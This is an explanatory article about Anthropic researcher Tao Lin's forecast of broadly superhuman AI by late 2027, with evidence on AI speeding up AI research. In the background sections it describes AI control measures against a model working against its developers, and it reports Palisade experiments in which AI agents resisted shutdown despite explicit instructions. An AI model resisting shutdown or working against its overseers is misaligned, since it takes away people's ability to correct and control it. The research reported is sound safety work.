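# Tao Lin's forecast of broadly superhuman AI by the end of 2027

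## Who is Tao Lin, and what did Lin say in November 2026?

Tao Lin is a researcher at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. In November 2026 Lin gave an hour-long video interview to Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Lin forecast that AI would match or exceed the best human experts in almost every field by roughly the end of 2027. Lin also discussed how such AI would affect people's work, how likely people are to lose control of it, and how fast companies should build it. Within ten days, news sites in India, China, Britain and the United States had covered the interview.

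The fullest written account comes from an Indian newspaper, in the Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*. According to that account, Lin made four main claims:

- "Broadly superhuman AI", Lin's term for AI that equals or beats the best human expert in almost every field, is about 1.3 years away.
- Nearly everyone will lose their current job and move to another occupation, and after that people could become permanently unemployable and depend on the state for money.
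- There is a chance of around 20 percent that AI eventually removes humanity from the equation, although Lin does not think outright extinction particularly likely.
- AI companies should cut the pace of their research to about a quarter of the current rate, because competition to ship models leaves too little time for safety testing.

Lin presented the late-2027 date as a personal forecast and not as an official position of Anthropic.

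Lin gave a date only for the arrival of superhuman AI. Lin cautioned that the change in employment would not happen overnight, since companies would first have to build better robots and then manufacture billions of them. The 20 percent figure has no deadline either. So someone could think Lin's date is twenty years too early and still agree about where the technology leads, or accept the date and expect people to keep working. Lin's call to slow down depends more on the date, because if superhuman AI were decades away, companies would have time to test their models without slowing down.

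### Lin's work at Anthropic

Former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. They thought powerful AI was probably coming whatever they did, and that it would be better if some of the leading developers worried about safety. The company therefore competes to build the most capable models and also employs people, including Lin, to study how those models could go wrong.

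Lin's title is "member of technical staff", which AI companies give to engineers and researchers of very different seniority. At the time of the interview, Lin had been at Anthropic for about a year and a half. 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员预测2027年底AI在几乎所有领域超越顶尖专家* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT Home, lists Lin's areas of work as automated alignment research, AI control and safeguards. Lin does not appear to be the poet and novelist Tao Lin, according to GOLIKEHELLMACHINE's blog post *Who is Work For?* (2026).

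Claude is a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce text of its own. Such models can also write software and work as agents, which means they carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a frontier model from a year or two ago is usually not one now.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people want from it. This is hard because developers don't write a model's goals into it directly. They train it by rewarding some outputs and discouraging others, then test it to find out what it has learned. A model that gives honest answers in every test might have learned to be honest, or it might have learned what testers like to see. The job of Anthropic's alignment team is to ensure that future models remain "helpful, honest,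 and harmless". Some of its staff train Claude to be this way, and others check whether it stays so in a broad range of circumstances.

Automated alignment research means having AI models do part of this work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) starts from two worries. Frontier models already help develop their successors, so alignment research may fall behind unless it gets the same help. People will also eventually have to align models smarter than they are, a problem researchers call scalable oversight.

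In one experiment, Anthropic asked Claude to find good ways of using a weak AI model to teach a stronger one. The weak teacher represents humans, and the strong student represents a future model that knows more than they do. If a student can learn to behave well from a less able teacher, people have some hope of supervising such a model. In a later project, Anthropic had Claude autonomously train other models to improve their scores on public alignment benchmarks, which cover faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic concedes that success in alignment research is enormously hard to measure, and that limits how much a better score proves.

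AI control starts from the more pessimistic assumption that alignment may have failed and the model may be working against its developers. Control researchers look for ways to still get useful work from it while preventing serious damage. For instance, they might restrict which files and machines the model can access, or have a weaker but more trustworthy model read everything it writes.

Lin now works on safeguards, the systems that monitor requests to Claude and block harmful ones, including requests about weapons and hacking. The danger they address comes mostly from the person using the model. Even a perfectly obedient model would need safeguards, because some users would want to hurt people.

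This background lends some authority to the forecast, but not to every part of it. Someone who has tried to get AI to do research has probably seen how much of a researcher's job it can do, and Anthropic's staff may also use models that the public cannot. But Lin's predictions about work depend on robots and labour markets, and none of the three jobs has much to do with either. People who already worry about AI also probably choose careers in AI safety more often than others do, so Lin's concern about losing control of AI may be as much part of the reason for the career as a result of it.

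### Palisade Research and the interview

Palisade Research is a charity in Berkeley, California. It says it studies how well AI can hack and whether people can control the most advanced models. Some of its experiments found that AI agents may actively resist shutdown in virtual environments, and in February 2026 it showed the same behaviour in a physical robot. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

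Palisade Research, which hosted the interview, has its own position on slowing AI down. Its job advertisement *Senior AI Researcher* lists its aims as raising policymakers' awareness of AI risks, slowing "potentially dangerous research" and speeding up technical work on safety. Lin's advice to the AI companies is very similar. Palisade's executive director, Jeffrey Ladish, also earlier helped to build the information security programme at Lin's employer, Anthropic, through the consulting company Gordian, according to a Singapore government profile, SCAI's *Jeffrey LADISH* (2025). None of this is a reason to doubt Lin's sincerity, but it makes it less likely that the interviewer pressed hard on whether 2027 is too early or whether a slowdown would work.

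Interviews like this are part of how Palisade tries to reach the public. In its fundraising appeal, *Help us research catastrophic AI risks and tell the world*, the group said it hoped to hire two or three people for science communication and two to four research engineers. It opened its YouTube channel on 19 February 2026. It also has a podcast of interviews with AI researchers. In the January episode, *Do AI Models Lie on Purpose?* (Palisade Research, 2026), Ladish talked to Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the safety organisation Apollo Research. Ladish may have interviewed Lin as well, but the Free Press Journal and the American technology site Futurism, in *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become “Permanently Unemployable”* (Wilkins, 2026), name only Palisade, not the interviewer.

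The interview took place on 15 November, according to 凤凰网. That was four days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, and some coverage emphasized the timing.

Accounts of Lin's exact words differ slightly. In Wilkins's version, Lin expects everyone to move to "a new occupation briefly". GOLIKEHELLMACHINE, a blog whose author lightly edited the passage and linked to a point about fifteen minutes into the video, has "a different occupation briefly". A more important difference is that in the blog's version, Lin puts the chance of AI taking over at less than 50 percent and then adds, "I don't know." Wilkins omits those three words, which are a useful reminder that Lin's numbers are estimates given aloud in conversation, with no calculation shown.

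Wilkins also quotes Lin as saying bluntly, "AI will be more capable than you, personally, very soon." Lin described a takeover milder than the word suggests, in which people might survive and even be content, in some sense, without having any control over the world. Lin compared this to the animated film *WALL-E*, in which machines look after human beings who have stopped doing anything for themselves.

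### AI in November 2026

Lin spoke during a run of new model releases. On 19 November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discussed recent models from three leading developers in *AI #195*: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into a single score, gave Fable 65 points, Astra 62 and Neon 61. The three companies were nearly level, which helps to explain the competitive pressure that Lin complained about.

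Mathematics gives some idea of what the strongest systems could do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes how the startup Physical Superintelligence's own research system proved a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The conjecture had been open since 2008. The system used a model that Anthropic had not released to the public, so outsiders could not try the best AI that existed in November 2026.

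AI was also speeding up the development of AI. On 10 November, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) highlighted a recent estimate by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR estimated that Anthropic, where Lin works, was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

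People much more senior than Lin were saying similar things in public. Clark reproduces a statement whose signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They write that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress. Mowshowitz thought that AI capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down, but added that it might not.

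## What does "broadly superhuman AI" mean, and when exactly is it due?

Lin defines broadly superhuman AI as AI that is at least as good as the best human expert in almost every field. Lin's examples include programming, filmmaking and politics, according to the Free Press Journal. These test the definition well because performance is harder to judge in each field than in the one before.

A company can give an AI and its best engineer the same programming task and compare the results, because it can check whether each program runs. Top engineers also do things that are hard to score, such as noticing that a design will cause trouble in two years. Still, few people doubt that some programmers are better than others, or that it's possible to find out which ones.

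Film critics don't agree on the best living director, and a director depends on actors, editors and often hundreds of other people. An AI might qualify by generating a whole film alone or by directing a human crew, which are quite different skills. The blogger Werdmuller (2026), in *AI will be able to defeat you, personally, very soon*, rejects this whole way of comparing people with machines, because measures of productivity "can't capture all that is valuable about the world". That is a fair point about the worth of a life, but Lin's definition only requires that people who know about films can usually agree which of two films is better.

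Politics is the hardest case because a politician's job depends on trust and legal standing as well as skill. An AI could be better than any human adviser at planning a campaign or guessing what the other side will accept, and still be unable to do that job. Members of the US House of Representatives must be at least 25 years old and have been citizens for at least seven years, which rules out every AI in 2027. Voters also like to be able to punish a politician who breaks a promise, and it isn't obvious how they would punish an AI. So Lin's claim about politics is much more plausible if it means that AI will be the best political strategist than if it means that AI will hold office.

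The definition allows exceptions, since AI has to reach this level only in *almost* every field. It is unclear how many exceptions Lin would accept, and the number depends partly on how the fields are divided. An AI that can't build a house has one exception if construction counts as a single field, but dozens if bricklaying, plumbing, roofing and so on are counted separately.

Lin's forecast is probably about thinking and not physical skill. Lin says companies still have to build better robots, which they wouldn't need if AI were going to match the best surgeons and bricklayers at physical work by late 2027. For example, an AI might plan an operation better than any surgeon but still need a person to perform it.

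Within each field, the bar is far higher than most employers need. A small business needs an accountant who gets its taxes right, not the best accountant in the world. AI could therefore compete for most accountants' jobs well before it counted as broadly superhuman. A headline in the Indian newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026) misses this distinction, saying that AI will become better than "humans" in almost every field. If that means ordinary humans, most of whom can't program at all, the claim is much weaker. Lin also sometimes used the lower bar, remarking that AI would soon be more capable than "you, personally".

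Other people have exaggerated Lin's definition. For example, a post on X reproduced in Mark (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI could make nearly everyone unemployable*, describes Lin as predicting "general superintelligence". Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond the best humans, whereas Lin's definition only requires AI to match them. An AI that matched the best humans in every field would still do more than any person has, since nobody is the world's best programmer, best director and best political strategist at once. A company could also run many copies of it.

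### How Lin's definition compares with others

Forecasters define the milestone differently, so two people can name the same year and mean different things. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the timelines update by Lifland and colleagues, uses the term TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI). Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, explains this as AI that matches or exceeds top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, each define AGI (artificial general intelligence) in their own way. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, asked about another milestone in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The table lists the milestones roughly from easiest to hardest.

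| Milestone | Whom the AI must match | In how much |
|---|---|---|
| Legg's "Minimal AGI" | A typical person | The cognitive tasks that people can typically do |
| Forecasting Research Institute's milestone | A professional at the 90th percentile, whom it must beat | Every mainly non-physical occupation |
| TED-AI | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Lin's broadly superhuman AI | The best human expert | Almost every field |
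| Hassabis's AGI | Humanity at its most able, on a strict reading | The full range of human cognitive abilities |

The 90th percentile is well below the very best. In a profession of a million people, 100,000 are at or above the 90th percentile. Lin's definition is nearly the same as TED-AI if it leaves out physical skill, and harder to meet if it doesn't.

Hassabis's definition of AGI is hard to place in the table. If he means an AI that can do every kind of thinking at an ordinary level, it belongs near the top with Legg's. But he has also proposed testing whether an AI that learned only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The best living physicist might well fail that test, so an AI could meet Lin's definition without being AGI in Hassabis's sense, even though "AGI" sounds like the more modest term. However, the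 test covers only one kind of ability, and given how good AI has become at mathematics, it might rediscover relativity before it makes a great film.

The exceptions could also change the order. Suppose an AI beats the best humans in 95 out of 100 non-physical occupations and is mediocre in the other five. Lin could reasonably call it broadly superhuman, but it would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test, which sets a lower standard for each occupation but covers *every* non-physical one.

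Lin's milestone is easy to confuse with the superhuman AI researcher, an AI that is better than the best humans at AI research but might be no good at anything else. The AI Futures Project's model treats the step from there to TED-AI as a matter of doing more AI research, which the new AI would presumably do very fast. Tadepalli points out that people who expect slower progress usually dispute this step, because they think it depends on things outside the laboratory, such as collecting data on other kinds of work.

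Lin's examples differ in how quickly results arrive. An AI researcher can run an experiment in a data centre and soon see which version of a model scores higher. A film takes months to make and longer to find its audience, and a politician may wait years for the next election. So if AI companies automate their own research in 2027, that wouldn't show that Lin was right about filmmaking and politics.

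### Being able to do a job and actually doing it

Lin's date is for when AI will be *able* to do the work. Employers might take much longer to use it. Lin made this distinction too. According to 凤凰网, Lin thought mass unemployment in 2027 extremely unlikely, because replacing people in the physical economy would take automated factories and supporting facilities as well as advanced robots. Wilkins doesn't make the distinction, and describes Lin as expecting nearly everyone to become permanently unemployable "in a span of mere months".

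AI can outperform people at a task without replacing them. Computers have been better at chess than every human player for about two decades, and people still pay to watch grandmasters. On office work, 凤凰网 cites Anthropic research which found that 68 percent of observed Claude use involved tasks that AI could in theory do alone. The report adds that this doesn't necessarily mean AI will replace actual jobs.

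Jobs can also disappear before AI is superhuman. Werdmuller argues that AI only has to be good and cheap enough for someone to decide that replacing a worker is profitable, and cites the American newspaper company McClatchy's treatment of its newsrooms as an example. An employer might even decide this by mistake, if the AI turns out to be worse than expected. For both reasons, unemployment figures are a poor way to check Lin's date.

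### Working out the date

Lin's forecast was made public with two timelines that don't quite match, 1.3 years and the end of 2027. Counting from 15 November 2026, 1.3 years is about 475 days and ends around 4 March 2028. The last day of 2027 is only 411 days, or 1.13 years, from the same start date. Gupta (2026), in *'All humans will become unemployable'*, gives a third figure, "15 months", which would end in mid-February 2028.

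Rounding explains Gupta's figure, since 1.3 years is 15.6 months, but it doesn't explain the end of 2027. Anything from 1.25 to 1.35 years rounds to 1.3, and counting that far from 15 November gives a date between mid-February and late March 2028. Someone counting from that day to the end of 2027 would have said 1.1 years.

The phrase "the end of 2027" may not be Lin's own. The post on X that Mark reproduces, dated 17 November, gives the forecast of about 1.3 years and then adds in a separate sentence, "That's roughly the end of 2027." This reads like the poster's own conversion for followers. The Free Press Journal used very similar words two days later, but it attributes the late-2027 timeline to Lin, so Lin may have mentioned the year elsewhere in the interview.

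Or Lin may have spoken earlier than the reports suggest. Counting back 1.3 years from the end of 2027 gives 12 September 2026, or any day from 25 August to 30 September if the figure was rounded. If Palisade recorded the interview then and released it in November, both figures would be right. 凤凰网 says Lin gave the interview on 15 November, while the Serbian site Štreberi, in *Istraživač Anthropica* (2026), says Palisade published it that day. Publication seems more likely, because YouTube shows when a video was published and reporters rarely know when it was filmed. Even so, two months would be a long delay for an interview about a fast-moving subject. Lin might also have worked out the 1.3-year figure in September and kept repeating it.

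Nine weeks is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any forecast of this kind, so the difference matters only if the result is close. A judge who wanted to be fair to Lin would wait until at least March 2028 to call the forecast wrong.

### What a single date leaves out

You can't tell from a date alone how confident a forecaster is. The end of 2027 could be Lin's median, meaning an even chance that AI is broadly superhuman by then. It could also be the time Lin considers most likely, or the average of all the times Lin considers possible. These three dates can be far apart, because broadly superhuman AI can't arrive much earlier than 2027 but could arrive decades later.

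Suppose someone gives broadly superhuman AI a 35 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 20 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029, 20 percent around 2035 and 15 percent around 2060. The most likely year is 2027, the median is 2028, when the cumulative chance passes 50 percent, and the average is about 2034. The forecaster could honestly give any of these years when asked when superhuman AI will arrive, but someone who heard "2027" might not realise that the forecaster thought it would probably take longer.

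The AI Futures Project avoids this by giving a probability for a fixed date. Tadepalli reports its forecast as a 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027. Lin could easily be unsure by several years in one direction, even though the decimal point in "1.3 years" makes the estimate look precise.

Lin's forecast also depends on how fast companies work. If they took Lin's advice and immediately cut their research to a quarter of its pace, and progress slowed in proportion, the remaining 1.3 years would become 5.2, and the date would move to January 2032. Presumably Lin was assuming that companies will ignore this advice, so the forecast wouldn't be wrong if they followed it and broadly superhuman AI didn't arrive by the end of 2027.

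It is also unclear whether the forecast comes true when a company has such an AI or when the company releases it. Developers often keep a new model to themselves for a while, so the two dates could be months apart. Lin's wording fits the earlier date better, because an unreleased model can still be as good as the best human expert, though outsiders would then have to wait for the evidence.

### How to tell whether Lin was right

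The most direct test would be a large contest. Organisers could pick 100 fields of mainly mental work at random from an official list of occupations, so that neither believers nor sceptics could choose favourable ones. In each field, a leading expert and an AI would spend several weeks on the same project, and other experts would compare the results without knowing which was which. The organisers would have to decide beforehand what "almost every" means. Ninety wins or ties for the AI out of 100 seems reasonable. They would also need to limit the AI's budget, or a company could win by spending huge sums on each project.

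Perhaps nobody will want to pay for that. A cheaper test is to check whether the best people in a field can still improve the AI's work. In chess, a grandmaster who overrules a top program usually makes its play worse. If broadly superhuman AI exists in March 2028, leading engineers who edit its code and famous directors who recut its films should usually make the work worse too. Political campaigns might start to prefer its plans to those of their most experienced strategists. Election results would be weaker evidence, since elections are few and depend on much besides strategy.

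Lin would be wrong if AI in 2028 were better than everyone at mathematics and programming but good lawyers, managers and film editors still routinely corrected its mistakes. Such AI might already have changed the world a great deal, but it wouldn't be broadly superhuman. Some warning of such a miss should be visible by the autumn of 2027. AI probably won't catch up with the best experts in hundreds of fields at once, so if Lin is right, by then it should have caught up in many fields where nobody can check the answer quickly.

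How much a miss should count against Lin depends on the probability Lin had in mind, so it would be worth asking Lin for a percentage before the deadline passes. Suppose Lin meant a 50 percent chance by the deadline, and a sceptic says 5 percent. If the AI arrives in time, the evidence favours Lin's view by ten to one. If it doesn't, Lin's view gave that outcome a 50 percent chance and the sceptic's gave it 95, so the evidence favours the sceptic by less than two to one. If Lin meant 90 percent, the same miss would favour the sceptic by more than nine to one.

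## What evidence points to a date as early as the end of 2027?

Press reports of the interview give Lin's date but no reasons for it. 凤凰网, for example, reports the forecast, describes Lin's job and then turns to unemployment. Lin may have explained the date in the video. Other people have argued for a similar date, but the coverage doesn't indicate whether Lin shares their reasoning.

The argument for this date is that AI has begun to speed up the development of AI, and that each speedup could lead to more. Much of the evidence comes from inside Anthropic.

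### How AI could speed up its own development

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that building a frontier model takes engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the machines and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

If a model takes over some of this work, such as writing the code for experiments, researchers can run more experiments each month and find improvements sooner. The company uses those improvements to train its next model, which can do work that the old one did badly, such as choosing the next experiment. That makes the researchers faster again. If AI eventually does all the work and builds its own successors, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

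The loop won't necessarily accelerate, because improvements also get harder to find. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and each further gain in efficiency takes more work. The loop accelerates only if research speeds up more quickly than it gets harder.

In this invented example, the first improvement takes 12 months, and every improvement makes research 1.5 times as fast. The table shows how many months each improvement takes, depending on how much harder it is than the one before.

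| Improvement | 1.2 times as hard | 1.5 times as hard | Twice as hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9.6 | 12 | 16 |
| Third | 7.7 | 12 | 21.3 |
| Fourth | 6.1 | 12 | 28.4 |
| Fifth | 4.9 | 12 | 37.9 |

If each improvement is only 1.2 times as hard as the last, the loop speeds up. In theory, infinitely many improvements would then fit into five years, but something would have to run out first, probably computer chips. If each improvement is twice as hard as the last, the loop slows down, but AI still helps a great deal. The fifth improvement would take about three years with AI, compared with 16 without it.

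Real companies also hire more people and buy more chips every year. Cotra thinks this growth used to offset the rising difficulty, which kept progress roughly steady. So AI only has to add a little to speed up progress for a while, but it has to add more and more to keep progress accelerating.

### How much of the work AI already does

Anthropic's best-known figure is that its typical engineer merged (added to the company's shared codebase) eight times as much finished code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The introduction to *When AI builds itself* gives the same multiple but uses 2021–2025 as the baseline. Output per engineer was already rising in 2025, so the two baselines shouldn't give exactly the same multiple, but the difference is probably small. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the merged code, up from a few percent before February 2025.

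Lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Some of the extra code is for jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful but probably not worth four years of an engineer's time, since nobody had started on them earlier.

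Coding is also only part of research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates how eight times as much code would affect a researcher's total output. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double total output in all the standard economic models Kwa tried. Part of the reasoning is that if other work were a strict bottleneck, it would limit the amount of code too. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of thinking and discussion. Then even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means that the bottleneck is looser than this, coding took up much more than half the time, or much of the extra code is worth less. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis and that Claude, not a second person, checked the maths.

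Anthropic's staff think AI helps them enormously. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as with no AI. The previous month, the median answer for an older model had been two times, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

However, people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial that METR (2026) describes in its February progress report, AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced software developers down. METR believes newer models do speed them up but can no longer measure the effect reliably, because some developers decline to take part or keep some of their work out of the study. Respondents to METR's May survey (2026) reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to twofold gain in the value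 of their work. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a fourfold productivity gain to mean that AI is as useful as making every employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and sitting in meetings. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were this useful. Anthropic also suspected that the true gain was somewhat below fourfold.

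Tests with a fixed goal are better evidence than polls. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so this result doesn't mean AI would make real training 52 times faster, but the rise within a year is hard to dismiss.

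Claude also did very well in the experiment on using a weak model to teach a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak teacher's performance and the best the student could do when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

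One rough argument for 2027 extrapolates from the length of the tasks AI can do. In March 2024 the best Claude model could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later the figure was 12 hours, and it was doubling about every four months. If that continued until the end of 2027, AI would be able to do tasks of about 450 hours, or eleven working weeks. However, these figures are for tasks at which the AI succeeds only half the time, and employers usually want a higher success rate. The tests are also reaching their limits. Mythos Preview was already near the longest tasks METR could measure, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities of public models in AI research were getting harder to measure.

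When AI does more of a company's work, the company doesn't speed up in proportion. If AI makes 90 percent of a project instant and the other 10 percent takes as long as before, the project is only ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

### Choosing the right experiment

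Anthropic considers research taste one of the main advantages people still have. Research taste is the ability to tell which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an idea. The loop could accelerate for a while even if AI had no taste, but people would still set the direction, and their time would limit the pace.

Anthropic tested this by finding 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. These results don't show that Claude has overtaken the researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when they were wrong. At 127 other moments,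 when the researcher had made a strong choice, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20 percent of the time.

Anthropic suggests that research taste might be "just another AI capability" that models lack at first and later acquire. The rise from 51 to 64 percent in five months fits that idea, but it concerns the choice of the next step within a project, not the choice of project.

Anthropic also tests whether AI can tell which studies are worth doing. Its TASTE test has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the AI has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with the answers about 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model Anthropic tested, scored 60 percent, while guessing would score about 50. A score this close to chance suggests poor judgement, though an AI with better taste than the experts would also lose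 points when it disagreed with them.

### METR's study of Anthropic

If AI helps Anthropic's researchers as much as they think, the company's models should be improving faster than they used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined whether they were.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no money from Anthropic but got free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. The data also covered unreleased models, although METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves, according to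 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, which METR defines as the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public support for this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single number. METR found that this number has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

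A doubled pace would make Lin's date less surprising, even without further acceleration. The thirteen and a half months from the interview to the end of 2027 would then bring about 27 months of progress at the old pace.

The estimate is fragile, however. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone who left out unreleased models could see a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived and no lasting change in speed.

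The cause of the acceleration is even harder to identify. METR is confident that Anthropic didn't simply start increasing its training compute faster. It thinks that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, and that AI accounts for most of the acceleration now. Its figure of 80 percent is a guess, and Tadepalli and others think it is too high.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, estimates how much faster the researchers would have to be to double the overall pace of AI progress. A model's ability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these two matter equally, researchers would have to be four times as fast to double the rate of algorithmic improvement,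 and nine times as fast to triple it. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because Anthropic has already made the easier discoveries.

That is almost suspiciously close to what Anthropic's staff reported in October 2026, when they said they worked 12 times as fast with the latest model. But they were answering informal polls with emoji on the messaging app Slack, and Tadepalli says METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

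Readers can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it from the report. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and said these details could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which of them depended on the missing evidence. The public case may well be weaker than the full one. But METR acknowledges that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

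Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

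The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a warning threshold if AI plausibly caused it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

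METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. That supports a date in 2027, although Anthropic removed METR's bottleneck analysis from the public version. A more serious limitation for Lin's forecast is that METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which mostly have clear answers, unlike problems in filmmaking and politics.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

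Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project used it to bring its own forecasts forward. Besides TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, the group forecasts two earlier milestones:

- An *automated coder* is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers with no AI.

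The group's computer model simulates the feedback loop in which AI automates first coding, then research taste, and each advance changes how fast the next one comes. The model measures progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The forecasters have to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) favors basing this estimate on how much AI speeds up software engineers. If engineers work three times as fast with AI, the extra speed is twice their original speed. The forecasters estimate how long this extra speed takes to double and extend the trend until AI could replace the engineers.

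In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's two main numbers, a doubled pace and an 80 percent share for AI, to conclude that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They appear to have calculated this as 2 to the power of 0.8, which is 1.74. The same formula gives only 1.3 with the pace of 1.4 that METR found when it included all developers.

A figure of 1.7 shocked the group. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of its model had given less than a 4 percent chance of that much acceleration by November 2026. The figure was also five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at only about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent.

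The group then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
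| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of this evidence points to 2027, but the pieces are not independent. Several rely on data from Anthropic, so if METR has overestimated the acceleration or the staff have overestimated their own speed, several of the dates will be wrong together. Davidson's model also assumes that better software alone can keep the loop accelerating, which is one of the main points in dispute.

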